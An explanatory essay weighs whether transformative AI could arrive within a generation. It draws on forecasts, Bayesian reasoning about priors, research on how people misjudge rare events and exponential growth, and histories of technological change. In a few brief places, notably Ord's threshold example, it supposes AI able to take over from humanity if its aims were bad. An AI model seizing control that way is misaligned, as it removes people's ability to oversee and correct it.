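# Could AI transform the world within a generation? Weighing the arguments against ordinary experience

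## What is being claimed, and why does it sound too extreme?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, through a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Some researchers and some heads of AI companies expect it within years or decades. Many people find this hard to believe because the world has changed gradually in their lifetimes, and they remember nothing like the shift from farms to factories, let alone from hunting to farming. People use the same words for claims of very different sizes, so the claim needs to be defined before anyone can weigh that experience against the arguments about AI.

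### How large a change

Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was choosing priorities for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, and wanted a term for AI's effect on the world, so an AI could qualify without being conscious or having most human abilities. Because this comparison leaves much to judgment, he added a more detailed test that an AI could pass in any of three ways. It could do, unaided, everything that human scientists do to develop a technology that then drives such a transition. It could do the work of most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or work that accounted for more than half of total wages, at about the cost of hiring people. Or it could itself be the technology that drives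 the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Five years later, Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) described transformative AI more loosely, as AI that brings "a new, qualitatively different future". Most of the essay is about one route to that future, AI that automates essentially all the human work of advancing science and technology. He called this PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, and singled it out because it could create a feedback loop. New ideas come from minds, and the number of human minds grows slowly. If software could do the whole job of research, its owners could copy it, and the copies could look for ways to make more and better copies, which would have more ideas in turn. He argued that the AI of 2021 did not start this loop because people still had to do some of the steps,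 which limited the pace. PASTA would not have to match humans at everything, so doubting that machines will ever have "artificial general intelligence", the usual name for AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, is not in itself a reason to doubt PASTA.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, instead sets the threshold at "civilisational changes" in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). His examples are AI able to take over from humanity if its aims were bad, AI that has left half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He accepts that the threshold is blurred, but points out that hikers climbing towards a cloud are right to bring a rope even though they cannot name the step at which they enter it.

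The blurred edges of these thresholds are fairly harmless, but the thresholds also measure different things. Mass unemployability concerns the economy, whereas the ability to take over concerns a machine, which could have that ability while everyday life looked much the same. In Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord himself says that a common mistake in the field is to forecast very different things under one name.

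In a short note on its definition of transformative AI, Open Philanthropy reported that most people who encountered the definition took it to mean something smaller, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" had accustomed them to a more modest idea. The note charts six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than any shown for the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) sort the looser uses of "transformative" into three levels. They call AI "narrowly transformative" if it irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons did, and "transformative" if it changes nearly every part of life, as electricity did. Only the agricultural and industrial revolutions reach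 the top level, "radically transformative", which is the level discussed here. Predicting that AI will matter as much as electricity is therefore a bold forecast, but it falls short of this claim.

### How soon

"Within the present generation" means within about 25 years, or by roughly 2051. Public argument often concerns a much shorter period. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ord uses Amodei as his example of a short forecast and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, as his example of a long one. Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045, which is still within the generation. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years.

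"This century" is looser again, since it allows more than 70 years. Karnofsky's companion essay, *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. A straight line between the first two figures gives roughly 35% by 2051. Most of the probability he assigns lies after 2036, so showing that nothing dramatic will happen in the next ten years would not refute most of his forecast. Likewise, a good argument that AI will eventually transform the world gives little reason to think that people now in middle age will see it.

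### Three claims in one

"AI will soon transform the world" combines three claims: that AI will reach a certain capability, such as doing the whole job of a scientist, that it will do so soon, and that society will change quickly once it has. A person can accept one of these claims and doubt another.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists, AI specialists, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public to predict AI progress and economic outcomes separately. It described scenarios for what AI could do by 2030 and told respondents that these concerned capability, regardless of how quickly AI was adopted. On average, economists gave a 61% chance of "moderate" or "rapid" progress. Even the moderate scenario includes AI that can handle almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days.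 Yet the median forecast for American economic growth was 2.5% a year, about half a percentage point above the usual official projections.

Economists gave a 14% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. If it came true, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year in 2050. The United States last grew faster than that over a whole decade between 1992 and 2001, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey. Many economists, then, can imagine AI outperforming people at most work while the economy grows about as fast as it did in the 1990s. They are far from sure of this, and their 80% range for growth in that scenario ran from 1% to 7%. Karger and colleagues found that the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different views of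 what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how fast AI would progress.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, hold a considered version of this position. They call advanced AI transformative and take seriously the prospect of AI that improves AI, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. Ord, who gives transformative AI even odds of arriving by 2038, also expects a lag between AI's capabilities and its effects. He compares a new superintelligent machine to a brilliant graduate who still lacks experience, contacts and other people's trust, and guesses that gaining these could take anywhere from six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

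Someone can also doubt only the timing. Erdil expects the automation of remote work to take until the 2040s, yet Karger and colleagues report that he and a co-author give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI that can broadly replace human labour arrives.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the view of those most convinced that AI will transform the world as a sequence: AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems, the resulting loop soon produces machines far beyond human ability, and those machines remake the world shortly afterwards. He observes that each step combines a claim about the direction of change with claims about its speed and scale, and he is sceptical of the claims about speed and scale.

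Separating the claims also makes it possible to estimate their combined probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone sees a 90% chance that the capability arrives at some point, a 60% chance that it arrives within 25 years if it arrives at all, and a 30% chance that rapid social change follows if it arrives in time. Multiplying these gives about 16%. The conclusion is unlikely even though no single step looked absurd. But 16% is far from negligible, and someone who strongly doubted only the last step might have expected a much smaller figure.

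### The reaction that it is "too wild"

Few people who dismiss the claim do such a calculation. They feel that it cannot be right. Karnofsky says this was his own first reaction, and he tries to explain it in his essay on the burden of proof. He suggests that people have in mind a simple picture of the matter, often too simple but still relevant, that makes the claim look very unlikely.

When a founder says that her start-up will be the next Google, a listener may find no flaw in her business plan and still not believe her. People have founded perhaps millions of start-ups, and almost none became anything like Google. Likewise, a listener needs no theory of education to doubt a prediction that college will be obsolete in ten years, because it has stayed very far from obsolete for hundreds of years.

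In both cases the simple picture supplies a starting probability and determines what the speaker has to show. The founder must explain how her company differs from all the others whose founders said the same. Several such pictures apply to transformative AI. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries. Most centuries cannot be the most important one. Enthusiasts have promised thinking machines before. Each picture gives its own starting probability, and these may not be close.

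Karnofsky is arguing for one side, and the reports he uses to answer most of these objections came from the organisation he helped to lead. But his account of the reaction is useful because it treats the doubter as someone with evidence. It also shows the limit of that evidence, since a listener who dismissed every founder with ambitions on Google's scale would have been right almost every time but wrong about Google. Karnofsky concedes that some people may be left with an intuition that no simple picture captures, and his method cannot address that intuition.

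### Turning the reaction into a number

A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before considering the specific evidence for it. People often take a prior from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a set of comparable cases.

Karnofsky's 2016 essay provides the numbers needed to calculate a base rate. He counted two epochal transitions in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300. There are 400 periods of 25 years in 10,000 years, and a revolution began in two of them, so the base rate is 0.5%. In the last 300 years, a revolution began in one of twelve such periods, or about 8%. The prior therefore changes by a factor of more than sixteen depending on where the count begins. Both figures are high in one respect, because they count only the start of each revolution, and both revolutions took much longer than 25 years to run their course.

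Bayes' rule says how far evidence should move a prior. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim, in the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives, are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 5% leaves 95% on the other side, so the odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

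The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The tutorial *Introduction to Bayes' rule* uses a medical example to show why multiplying the prior odds by this factor works. Of 100 students, 20 have a disease. A test comes out positive for 90% of the sick students and 30% of the healthy ones, so 18 sick students and 24 healthy ones test positive. The chance that a student who tests positive is sick is therefore 18 in 42, or 43%. In odds, the prior is 1 to 4. A positive result is three times as likely for a sick student as for a healthy one, so multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4. Dividing the first number by the sum of both turns odds back into a probability, and 3 divided by 7 is again 43%.

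Under this rule, the start-up founder's confidence is weak evidence that she will succeed. Most founders who fail were confident too, so her confidence is about as likely whether she goes on to succeed or fail. Its Bayes factor is close to 1, so it barely changes the odds.

Now suppose that someone gives transformative AI within 25 years a prior of 5%, and then meets evidence ten times likelier in a world where it is coming than in one where it is not. The prior odds of 1 to 19 become 10 to 19. Ten divided by 29 is 34%. The person has moved from thinking the claim far-fetched to giving it about one chance in three, and would still bet against it. Other starting points and other strengths of evidence give very different results:

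| Prior | Bayes factor 3 | Bayes factor 10 | Bayes factor 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (1 to 199) | 1.5% | 5% | 33% |
| 5% (1 to 19) | 14% | 34% | 84% |
| 8% (1 to 11) | 21% | 48% | 90% |

Two people can therefore agree completely on how strong the evidence from AI is and still reach estimates of 5% and 48%, because they counted history differently. Arguing about the latest AI system would not resolve their disagreement.

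Further evidence multiplies the odds again, and a factor below 1 lowers them. If the person at 10 to 19 learned something half as likely in a world headed for transformation as in one that isn't, the odds would fall to 5 to 19, or 21%. This works only when each item adds something new. Ten experts who have all studied the same chart do not provide ten separate Bayes factors. Doubters can make the same mistake. Someone who starts at 0.5% because history moves slowly, and then lowers her estimate because her own forty years were uneventful, has probably counted those forty years twice.

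## How much can one person's experience rule out?

Suppose a fifty-year-old woman who has always lived in a rich country says "nothing like this has happened in my life," and she is right. Her observation is evidence, and its strength depends on how likely fifty such years would have been if a transformation were on its way.

### The problem of induction

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Logic cannot justify it, since we can suppose without contradiction that bread will stop nourishing people tomorrow. Experience cannot justify it either. The argument that the past will remain a good guide because it has been one so far already assumes that the future will resemble the past.

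Russell (1912) gave the best-known illustration in *The Problems of Philosophy*. A man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck, and Russell remarks that the bird would have done better with "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature". In the same chapter, *On Induction*, he considers the reply to Hume that people may have experience of the future after all, since every past day was once in the future and turned out much like the days before it. Russell answers that they have experience only of past futures, and the question is about future ones.

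Doubting that the past is any guide to the future counts against every forecast. An enthusiast who extends a curve of AI progress and a sceptic who extends fifty quiet years both rely on the past, but they disagree about which part of it to follow.

Russell also writes in this chapter that probability is always relative to certain data, which helps more with that disagreement. A man who has seen a great many swans, all of them white, reasons soundly when he concludes that all swans are probably white, even though black swans exist. But if he then learns that colour varies a great deal within many species, he should become less sure. The chicken's only data were its feedings. By Russell's principle, each feeding made the next one more probable, so a chicken that reasoned this way would have been most confident on its last morning, even though knowing why people keep chickens would have outweighed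 all those feedings.

### Fifty quiet years in numbers

Suppose a transformation has the same chance, p, of beginning in every year. The chance of fifty years without one is then (1 − p)^50. If p were 10%, that chance would be about 0.5%, so the fifty-year-old can reasonably dismiss a 10% rate. If p were 1%, the chance would be about 61%, so her life so far would not be surprising.

Statisticians commonly draw the line at 5%, rejecting any rate that would have made the observation less likely than that. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

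(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

Dividing 3 by the number of years gives nearly the same answer, 6%. A yearly rate of 5.8% may sound low, but it compounds. The chance of at least one transformation in the next 25 years at that rate is

1 − (1 − 0.058)^25 ≈ 78%

On the evidence of her own life alone, then, she cannot exclude a 78% chance that the world will be transformed before she is 75. Longer records narrow the range slowly:

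| Years without a transformation | Highest yearly rate not excluded | Chance within 25 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 92% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 78% |
| 80 | 3.7% | 61% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 31% |

Getting the last figure below 5% would take about 1,460 quiet years. Pooling the experience of a hundred fifty-year-olds does not help, because they have all lived through the same fifty years. A longer record has to come from history, which includes the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

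The 78% is an upper bound, and nothing in the calculation suggests that the true figure is close to it. Fifty quiet years fit a yearly rate of one in a million even better than a rate of 5.8%. Similarly, someone whose house has not burned down in fifty years could not rule out a 5.8% yearly risk of fire from that fact alone, but she would be foolish to expect a fire, because she has other information about how often houses burn.

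Fifty years without a transformation are weak evidence that the yearly chance of one is low. If that chance is 0.1%, a transformation within 25 years is about 2% likely, and fifty quiet years have a probability of 95%. If it is 2%, those figures are about 40% and 36%. Fifty quiet years therefore favour the lower rate by a Bayes factor of about 2.6. That is a real reason to lean towards the lower rate, but other evidence for the higher one could easily outweigh it.

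All of this assumes a constant rate. If the cause of a transformation is growing, the quiet years are even weaker evidence that none is coming. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance is 1% this year and has been doubling every ten years. The chance of no transformation in the past fifty years would then have been 86%, yet if the doubling continues, the chance of one in the next 25 years is 51%. Someone living in that world would most likely have the same memories as someone in a world where a transformation will never happen. The chicken was in a similar position, since the farmer had more reason to kill it as it put on weight. The rate could also be falling, perhaps because people made the easiest great inventions first, and then the table would overstate the danger of surprise.

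### Learning the odds by living

People judge whether something could happen by what they have experienced, rather than by doing these calculations. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) tested how choosing from experience differs from choosing when told the odds. In the study, 100 students in Haifa each made three choices from a set of six, and each choice was between two gambles. Half of the students read the odds, for example "4 points with a probability of 80%, otherwise nothing" against "3 points for certain". The other half were not told the odds and instead saw two buttons, one for each gamble. Each press showed one outcome drawn from that gamble, and students could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

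In that example, 36% of the readers took the risky option despite the chance of getting nothing, compared with 88% of the students who had sampled by pressing buttons. The difference reversed when the rare outcome was a prize. Given a choice between a 2.5% chance of 32 points and a 25% chance of 3 points, 64% of the readers chose the long shot, but only 12% of the samplers did. Across all six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

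Much of the explanation is that the samplers stopped early. The median student pressed the buttons only 15 times. Small samples tend to miss rare events, and 78% of the samplers saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied. They also relied more on what they had seen last. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, and the first half only 59%. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, report an objection by the psychologists Fox and Hadar, who attributed the result to sampling error. On that view, the students may have weighed what they saw sensibly, but most had seen too little of the rare event. This is little reassurance about conclusions drawn from an uneventful life, because a small sample can mislead someone who reasons well.

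For events on this scale, a lifetime is a smaller sample than 15 button presses. Over the last 300 years, a great transition began in one of the twelve 25-year periods. At that rate, a person who lives through two 25-year periods has an 84% chance of seeing none begin.

The experiment is only partly comparable to judging AI. In the experiment, "rare" meant a probability of 20% or less, the odds never changed, and students could press again for more evidence. People also learn about AI from forecasts and films as well as from experience. That puts them partly in the position of the students who read the odds and chose as if rare events were likelier than stated. Someone who has spent years reading detailed scenarios of an AI takeover may therefore give them too much weight because of how she learned about them, just as her neighbour, who relies on experience, gives them too little.

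### Growth that looks like nothing

A well-known puzzle describes a patch of lily pads that doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48. It covers half the lake on day 47, though many people answer day 24. On day 40 the patch covers less than half a per cent of the lake, so someone who visited every day until then would have seen almost entirely open water each time.

In 1975, the psychologists William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria tested how well people predict exponential growth. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) explains that participants saw an index of air pollution for five successive years, 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and guessed its value five years later. The experimenters counted 25,000 as the correct answer. In some versions of the task, 90% of participants guessed less than half of that, and two-thirds guessed less than a tenth. Drawing the series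 as a curve did not improve the guesses.

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, expressed the 1975 result as a formula. Most people extended a series of numbers as if the exponent, which sets the speed of growth, were about a fifth of its true size. The pollution index multiplies by about 2.7 each year. With a fifth of the exponent, it would multiply by only 1.2, and five more years would take it from 148 to about 400. (This calculation sets the formula's second constant, which varied from person to person, to 1.) Timmers and Wagenaar then showed students falling series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, where the best prediction five years on is 3. The students did much better, and about a quarter got it right. People may therefore find it easier to track a technology's progress by the falling price of what it does than by its rising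 output.

Teichman and Zamir cite a critic of the 1975 study who showed that its numbers did not exactly follow an exponential function and pointed out that participants had no particular reason to expect pollution to grow exponentially. But later experiments with other designs found the same error, and the pandemic let researchers test for it with real growth. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, recruited Americans online in the second half of March 2020. In one study, participants estimated the number of American cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. The guesses rose in nearly a straight line, and participants underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

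In another of their studies, all participants knew the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days. Some guessed the number 15 days ahead in one go. Others worked up to it in five steps of three days, and their final guesses were 173% higher. Both groups had the same facts, so the first had not followed the doublings through. Guesses also depend on how the growth is stated. *Intuition and exponential growth* reports a median guess of 15,000 for an epidemic growing by 26% a day, when the true answer was 999,253. When the same growth was described as doubling every three days, the median guess was 256,000, which is much closer but still only about a quarter of the true number. Living through the pandemic did not correct the error either. The 122 participants in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* still guessed far too low during it, especially from charts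 with an ordinary linear scale.

Kucharski suggests in *Exponentially counterintuitive* that exponential growth is counterintuitive partly because we are more familiar with proportional change. Running a bath for twice as long uses twice as much water, and most daily tasks work like that.

These experiments apply only partly to technology. The researchers could mark guesses as wrong because they knew how the series continued. Outside the laboratory, exponential growth usually ends. Teichman and Zamir note that in a closed system it often flattens into an S-shape, as when a virus runs out of people to infect. Someone who habitually guesses low will therefore fail the test but may still do well in life. Nobody knows where AI's growth would flatten, and rising scores or computing budgets would not necessarily transform the world. Although the bias cannot show that AI is on an exponential path,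 it does show that a person would probably feel that nothing much was building up even if something were.

### February 2020

At the end of February 2020, the United States had a few dozen known cases of the new coronavirus. A month later it had 200,000, according to Lammers and colleagues. That is roughly twelve doublings in 31 days, although part of the rise came from wider testing. Anyone who looked at Italy, where the outbreak was a few weeks ahead, could have predicted the rise, and some people did. A student in New York could work out that hundreds of thousands of Americans might die, ask her university to move classes online, warn her parents against going to a big party, and still be shocked when the campus closed. Her forecast was correct, but it felt unreal to her because the shops were open and nobody she knew was ill.

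She was right about the shops. With a few dozen known cases among some 330 million people, the streets were about equally likely to look normal whether the disease was about to spread or die out. Normal-looking streets therefore had a Bayes factor close to 1 and gave her no reason to doubt the calculation. It is harder to say how far to trust such a feeling in general.

Many educated people were drawing the opposite lesson at the time. A blog post, *The well-meaning but useless or counterproductive social science establishment* (2025), describes an op-ed of 28 February 2020 titled "The Cognitive Bias That Makes Us Panic About Coronavirus", which cited a good deal of social science. A writer can find a psychological bias to explain either alarm or calm, but finding out how fast the virus was spreading required looking at the case counts.

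PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* reported in September 2025 that Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, had compared doubts about AI progress with the public reaction to the early weeks of Covid-19. The comparison is fair as psychology, but the forecasters of 2020 had advantages that AI forecasters lack. They understood how an infection spreads, and they could check a three-day doubling time within a week. They could also watch the epidemic happen in another country first, whereas no country is a few weeks ahead of the rest in being transformed by AI.

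Covid is also a case that people remember because the alarm was justified. Most alarms end more like the one in 1976, when the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. A person who has lived through several dozen alarms has learned that a confident warning, even from qualified people, is not enough on its own. That is a much better reason for doubt than her life having been quiet, because it rests on many cases whose outcomes she saw.

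### Where experience is strong

Her knowledge of how slowly things get done also comes from experience. By fifty she has waited for planning permission, seen an employer take three years to replace its accounting software, and worked with people who kept using the old system after that. If she has followed fifty large building projects and none finished on time, the earlier formula excludes an on-time rate above 5.8%. This time the bound is useful as it stands, because she wants to know only about the next project. The figure does not compound over 25 years, and the next project will probably resemble the last fifty.

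This knowledge bears mainly on the claim that society will change quickly once AI is capable enough. An engineer who has spent her career connecting power stations to the grid has good reason to doubt that a new industry will appear in a year, even if AI designs it. Concrete takes time to cure, and a trial of a drug meant to prevent heart attacks has to run until enough participants have had one. The engineer has far less basis for judging whether a machine will be able to do a scientist's whole job, because nothing in her career has tested that.

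Even here the rate varies. In March 2020, universities that normally needed a year to approve a new course moved nearly all their teaching online within about two weeks. The emergency was obvious and the video software already existed, and most classes went back to the lecture hall when the emergency ended.

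## How much has technology changed the world within past lifetimes?

An American who lived from about 1870 to 1940 saw more technological change than one who has lived from about 1970 until today. Both saw much more than a European farmer who died before 1700.

### Three lives

In *The end of economic growth*, the American economist Robert Gordon (2016) cites an estimate that the western world's economy grew by 0.06% a year between AD 1 and 1820. At that rate, it grew about 3% in fifty years, which a single bad harvest could hide. A farmer could live through war, plague and a change of religion, but he worked, travelled and lit his house much as his grandparents had. According to Gordon, even a child born in 1820 entered an almost medieval world of candlelight and folk remedies, where nobody travelled faster than a horse or a sailing ship.

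Gordon's article is an extract from his book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, which is largely about the second life. In 1870, a working-class family carried its water in from outside, warmed it over the hearth and bathed in a kitchen tub, some only once a month. More than half of men farmed. No American home had electric wiring in 1880, but by 1940 nearly every urban home did. By then 94% of homes had water and sewer pipes, more than 80% had flush toilets and 56% had refrigerators. The number of registered motor vehicles rose from 8,000 in 1900 to 26.8 million in 1930, or about nine for every ten households. In Iowa, 93% of farmers owned a car by 1926, as Knowledge at Wharton notes in an article on the book. Life expectancy at birth for white American males rose from 45.2 years in 1870 to 64.2 in 1940, according to the Cato Institute's *Great data disappointing economics*.

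Gordon's housing figures seem to describe the cities. Jason Crawford (2020), who writes about the history of progress, gives lower figures for 1940 in his review of the book, with about 70% of homes having running water and 60% an indoor flush toilet. Many Americans were therefore still using outhouses at the end of this period, especially in the rural South, which Gordon treats as an exception.

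Home life has changed less during the third life. Gordon argues that progress since 1970 has been fast mainly in entertainment, communication and information technology, on which Americans spent only about 7% of GDP in 2014. He thinks the microwave oven is the only newer kitchen appliance that made much difference. Cars do the same job as in 1970, though more safely, and flying has become less comfortable. The economist Paul Krugman makes the same point in *'Futurism' is in the past* by imagining a modern visitor to a 1940s apartment. It would have plumbing, a gas range, electric light, a refrigerator and a telephone, so the visitor could live there, though they would miss the internet.

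U.S. life expectancy has also risen more slowly since 1970. According to Gordon, it rose from 45 to 72 years between 1870 and 1970, or 2.7 years per decade. It reached 79 in 2024, according to the CDC's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026), an average gain of about 1.3 years per decade since 1970.

Productivity growth is an incomplete measure of how much technology changed people's lives. Gordon (2016), in *Off Its Pinnacle*, reports that American output per hour of work grew by 2.82% a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 1.62% from 1970 to 2014. It grew by only 1.5% a year from 1890 to 1920, when electricity, telephones and cars were first spreading. Gordon attributes the slow growth in that period partly to factories taking decades to make good use of electricity, and partly to GDP leaving out much of what people gained, such as clean running water and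 a fall in infant mortality from 22% in 1890.

### What Gordon's comparison leaves out

Gordon's comparison depends on how much weight we give to the home and the body. Krugman agrees with most of it but suspects that social media matters more to people than Gordon allows. Biology has also advanced a great deal since 1970 without changing people's homes. Scientists had not sequenced a human genome before the twenty-first century, and people notice a new car more easily than a disease they never catch.

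The comparison also covers only one country. Gordon chose the United States because it had led the developed nations in technology since the Civil War. He points out that western Europe and Japan largely caught up in the second half of the twentieth century, and that China followed. A person who grew up in a Chinese village in the 1970s may have lived through many of the changes Americans saw between 1870 and 1940, in less time. So nearly all of daily life can change within a few decades. But China could adopt technologies that other countries had already invented and tested, whereas nobody has yet worked out how to run a society with transformative AI.

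Max Roser, in Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023), draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. His timeline begins with stone tools 3.4 million years ago. Our ancestors took another 2.4 million years to control fire, and farming, writing and the wheel came several thousand years apart. For most of that time, the technologies people knew as children were still central to their lives in old age. In recent generations, people have commonly grown old among technologies they could not have imagined when they were young. Many people lived through both the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 and the Moon landing 66 years later. Roser concludes that he will probably see things in his lifetime that seem unimaginable to him now, and he thinks AI is the most likely cause.

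The two accounts are compatible, because Roser dates inventions and Gordon asks how much they altered an ordinary day. The Moon landing is one of the most impressive events on Roser's timeline, but it had very little effect on housework. Gordon's question is more relevant to the claim that AI will change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, because a brilliant invention that left most of life unchanged would not meet that standard. Roser's history is a better guide to whether the inventions themselves could surprise us. Neither account supports treating the past fifty years in a rich country as normal, since change in those years was extraordinarily fast by Roser's standard and much slower than in the century before by Gordon's.

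### Fifty years old in 1945

Someone who turned 50 in 1945 was a child when the Wright brothers first flew. By middle age that person had seen cars, radio and tanks arrive, centuries-old empires collapse, communists take power in Russia, two world wars and the atomic bomb. An American who is 50 today has lived through a much calmer period, though it still included the end of the Soviet Union, the attacks of September 2001, a financial crisis, a pandemic and the spread of computers, the internet and smartphones.

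Wars and revolutions account for much of the difference, so it doesn't measure technology alone, but it still matters for the feeling that transformative AI is too wild to be true. The person of 1945 would probably have found a transformed world easier to accept, without knowing any more about AI. To the extent that this feeling depends on when a person was born, it is weak evidence about what AI will do.

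Living through upheaval can mislead people too. In 1967, after several decades of rapid change, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Krugman judges that their predictions were mostly wrong, and adds that the fundamentals of life have changed much less since 1970 than almost anyone expected. Kahn and Wiener had projected rapid change into a slower period. Someone who expects the next 25 years to resemble the past fifty could be making the opposite mistake and underestimating how much will change.

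### Counting transitions

The base rate of 0.5% per 25 years, from two transitions in about 10,000 years, depends on what counts as a transition as well as on the starting date:

| Count starts | Events counted | 25-year periods | Share in which an event began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years ago | farming, industry | 4,000 | 0.05% |
| 10,000 years ago | farming, industry | 400 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 years ago | the same, plus electricity, nuclear weapons and the internet | 400 | 1.25% |
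| 1700 | industry | 13 | 8% |
| 1700 | industry, electricity | 13 | 15% |
| 1700 | industry, electricity, nuclear weapons, the internet | 13 | 31% |
| 1800 | industry | 9 | 0% |

Starting in 1700 is not a neutral choice, because anyone who makes it knows that the industrial revolution came a few decades later. Starting in 1800 instead leaves no events to count. Even with a fixed starting date, one event in thirteen periods is very little data, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2% to 36% per period.

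Adding events changes the prior even more. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 10 would raise a prior of 0.5% to 5%, but it would raise a prior of 31% to 82%. That 82% would be the probability of something at least as important as the internet, which many people who doubt that AI will be transformative already accept, and it could easily be mistaken for strong support for transformative AI. There is a reasonable argument for counting electricity, because Gordon considers the wave of inventions that included it more important than the first industrial revolution. Nuclear weapons and the internet are harder to defend as equally large events. Someone who counts them should probably count railways and antibiotics too, until nearly every period contains a "transition" and the word loses its meaning.

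A stricter definition, however, would count only transitions completed within 25 years. Neither transition was, so the count would be zero wherever it starts.

An Open Philanthropy report on forecasting artificial general intelligence tries to avoid choosing a starting date by weighting each year by its technological progress, on the assumption that a transformation is likelier in a year of rapid progress. Whether progress is measured by population, economic growth or French income per person, the nearly 7,000 years from 5000 BC to 1956 contain only as much of it as 139 to 220 years at the modern pace. From two past transformations, the report derives an upper limit of about 1 in 130 a year, or 18% over 25 years, on the chance of artificial general intelligence, which is only one of the things that could transform the world. The report calls all its arguments of this kind "fairly weak" and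 allows that history may contain no development as large as this one would be. Still, the weighting answers a real objection to the 0.5% estimate, which treats the next 25 years as no likelier to bring a great invention than 25 years in the Stone Age.

### Sudden jumps

Transitions are so rare that counting them will never settle much. Single technologies provide more cases. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which a small research group updated until 2020, the researchers looked for sudden jumps in 38 measures of technology, such as the length of the longest bridge or the speed of a message across the Atlantic. They expressed each jump in years of earlier progress:

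size of jump = (new record − old record) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the old record

If a measure that had been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. The researchers also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) reports jumps equal to at least a century of earlier progress in 15 of 38 measures, but many of these followed patchy or erratic trends. Twelve measures, or 32%, had a clear jump of that size, caused by ten events. Before 1945, chemists had taken about a thousand years to raise explosive power per unit of weight from half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Over seven thousand years, the tallest structures had grown from 5 to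 13 metres, and then the Egyptians built the Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres. In 1858 the first transatlantic telegraph cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, while the fastest ships took more than a week. The cable failed after about a month, and eight years passed before another one worked.

Some sudden jumps came from steady progress. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not compete for the Atlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, went about four times as fast as the record-holding liner. Earlier crossing times gave no sign of this jump, but anyone who had followed the range of aeroplanes might have expected it.

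A big jump did not always matter much. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was some 400 years ahead of the trend, but its owners never filled its holds and lost money for years. Conversely, several famous inventions produced no clear jump in the measures the researchers checked. American deaths from syphilis were already falling fast before penicillin could have had much effect. AlexNet, an important 2012 image-recognition program in the history of AI, was only a few years ahead of a short earlier trend, and chess programs improved very smoothly.

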